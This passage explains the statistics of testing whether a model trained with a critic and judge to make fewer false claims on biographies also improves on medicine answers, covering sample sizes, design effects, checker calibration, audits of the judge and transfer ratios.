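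The comparison is clearest when both versions decline the same number of questions. If model A declined 300 of the 1,000 questions at random, it would have 420 right answers and 280 wrong ones. B has 550 right and 150 wrong, so it is clearly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. But if A with a consistency check also declined 300 and got 545 right and 155 wrong, the critic would have added almost nothing. The hospital would still benefit from B, but a much cheaper method would have given it nearly the same benefit.

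### How many claims to check

A small test can easily miss a real gain or find one by chance. Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in flagged claims from 20% to 14%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For independent claims, each version of the model then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ (0.20 − 0.14)² ≈ 610

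claims.

Claims in the same answer are not independent. If a model confuses two drugs with similar names, most of what it writes about one of them may be wrong. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variation that lies between groups. When each answer contributes B claims, the developer has to multiply the sample size by the "design effect":

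1 + (B − 1) × ρ

With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 2.9. The test then needs about 1,770 claims, or 89 answers, from each version.

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, measured a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 observations from each prompt. Its 2,400 observations gave as much information as 407 independent ones. If claims about medicines were as strongly correlated, the developer would need about 3,600 claims from 180 answers. The developer could roughly estimate the correlation from a pilot of a few dozen answers before choosing a sample size.

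Checking a few claims from each of many answers is more efficient. With five randomly chosen claims per answer and a within-answer correlation of 0.1, the design effect falls to 1.4, and about 860 claims from 172 answers are enough. Generating twice as many answers takes much less effort than checking twice as many claims.

Repeating a question creates the same problem. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in notes that an AI agent keeps for itself, used 360 runs based on only 36 facts from Wikidata. The correlation between runs on the same fact was 0.077, which raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164. The usual correction gave an interval that included zero. A cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups (here, facts with all their runs) and recalculates the result, gave an interval that excluded zero. The paper treats the bootstrap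 as the better method. When a result is this close, the choice of method determines the conclusion, so the developer should choose one before seeing the data.

For the medicine test, a bootstrap would resample whole questions, keeping all the versions' answers to each question together. Some questions are hard for every version, and comparing the versions question by question removes much of the variation caused by difficulty.

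Running the checker several times on each claim adds little information, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If its verdicts on a claim have a correlation of 0.5, eight verdicts give less information than two independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends measuring this correlation separately for true and false claims. Otherwise, a checker that always accepts true claims and rejects false ones would seem to have highly correlated errors.

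These sample sizes are for claims that a machine can check. Expert labels cost much more, but the test needs fewer of them, because experts would see the whole eight-point fall from 20% to 12% instead of the six points that the checker sees. That takes about 330 independent claims from each version. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how many labels a checker can save. When the developer has far more machine-checked claims than expert labels, the ratio is roughly

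labels needed with the checker ÷ labels needed without it ≈ 1 − r²

where r is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth. Applied to each version of the model, the better checker reduces the requirement to about 150 labels, and the weaker one to about 240. If the pharmacists label five claims from each answer, the design effect raises these figures to about 210 and 340.

The whole comparison on medicines would therefore take 400 to 700 expert labels, and the biographies would take roughly as many again. This is far fewer than a training set would need, but it is only enough to compare the trained and untrained models across all the questions together. To draw a separate conclusion about rare or recent facts, the developer would need about the same number of labels for each group.

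Calibrating an AI judge isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to give a more precise result than the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Lee and colleagues' formula uses the labels less efficiently than PPI++ does, so calibration might work better with PPI++.

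### Testing the critic and the judge

If the hospital's system will use a critic and a judge, the developer can test them before running any debates about medicines. Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part audit to test whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

Suppose the pharmacists have labelled 300 claims, 60 of them false. The critic and the judge each classify all 300 without seeing the other's verdicts. The table includes macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for true and false claims.

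| Model | False claims caught, out of 60 | True claims disputed, out of 240 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24 | 24 | 0.66 |
| Critic with good knowledge of medicine | 42 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Critic with little more knowledge than the judge | 27 | 24 | 0.68 |

The judge can learn something from the first critic but almost nothing from the second, even if the second was excellent on biographies. With only 300 claims, the gap between 0.66 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance.

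The developer can test whether the judge checks objections by planting false ones. They give the judge some true claims paired with confident but wrong objections, and some false claims paired with correct objections. A judge that rejects nearly every claim paired with an objection is accepting the objections without checking them. The planted objections should resemble those the critic makes, because a judge may reject a crude false objection and still accept a subtle one.

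If the developer plans to keep training with an AI judge on medicines, one audit at the start isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues could track their judge's accuracy throughout training because a program could check every new mathematics answer.

For medicines, short questions with known answers can serve the same purpose. Longer answers need new expert labels at each stage. The pharmacists might label 100 new claims at each of five stages of training. If 20% of claims are false, each sample estimates the error rate to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline.

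The developer can use these labels to decide when to stop training, but the final test then needs different questions. Otherwise, the developer would pick the version that happened to do best on the test questions, and its score would be too high.

### How much of the gain carried over

The transfer ratio compares the two improvements:

transfer ratio = gain in the new domain ÷ gain in the original domain

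Suppose, after correction, the share of false claims fell from 20% to 8% in biographies and from 20% to 12% in answers about medicines. The gains are 12 and 8 percentage points, so the transfer ratio is 8/12, or about 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean the whole gain carried over, and a negative ratio would mean training made the model worse at the new task.

It is essential to correct the error rates for each checker's accuracy before calculating the ratio. If training removed 12 points of errors in both domains, the true ratio would be 1. Without this correction, the better checker would show a drop of 9 points for biographies and the weaker one a drop of 5.4 points for medicines, giving a ratio of 0.6.

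The developer also has to choose whether to measure gains in percentage points or as relative reductions, meaning the share of errors removed. Suppose errors fell from 40% to 20% in one domain and from 10% to 5% in another. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.25 in percentage points but 1 in relative terms. The relative measure is usually fairer when the starting rates differ, since a model can't cut its error rate by 20 points if only 10% of its claims were false.

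The ratio of the two gains is very uncertain because both gains are uncertain. In the example, a test just large enough to detect the eight-point gain would put it between about 2 and 14 points. With a similar sample for biographies, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.1 to 1.2. Narrowing it to 0.25 either side of the estimate would take about five times as many claims. If the original gain was close to zero, the ratio is meaningless, and the developer should report only the two gains.

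The developer should write down the main measure, the penalty and the meaning of each possible outcome before the test, because someone who has seen the results can easily find a question group or a penalty that makes the method look good. For medicines, the rules might be as follows.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The interval for the gain is entirely above zero, and correct claims fall by less than 5% | Some of the gain carried over |
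| The interval for the transfer ratio is also entirely above 0.5 | Most of the gain carried over |
| The interval for the gain is entirely below 3 points | Little or none of it carried over |
| Abstention alone does as well at the same coverage | The gain may be real, but it didn't need the critic |
| Anything else | The test was too small to decide |

The 3-point limit is a quarter of the original gain, and the hospital might choose a different one. It should also set a separate limit for dangerous errors, because a model could make fewer false claims overall but more mistakes about doses, and an average wouldn't show this.

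The example's gain of 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 14, meets the first rule if the model has kept nearly all its correct claims. It doesn't meet the second, so the hospital would know that training on biographies had helped with medicines, but not whether all of the benefit had carried over or only a small part.

Checking more claims about medicines would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show whether the model had improved at law or finance. To claim that a method works across new domains, a developer generally needs to choose several before seeing any results, test the method in each, and report them all. Checking 100 answers in each of five domains would support that claim better than checking 500 answers about medicines.
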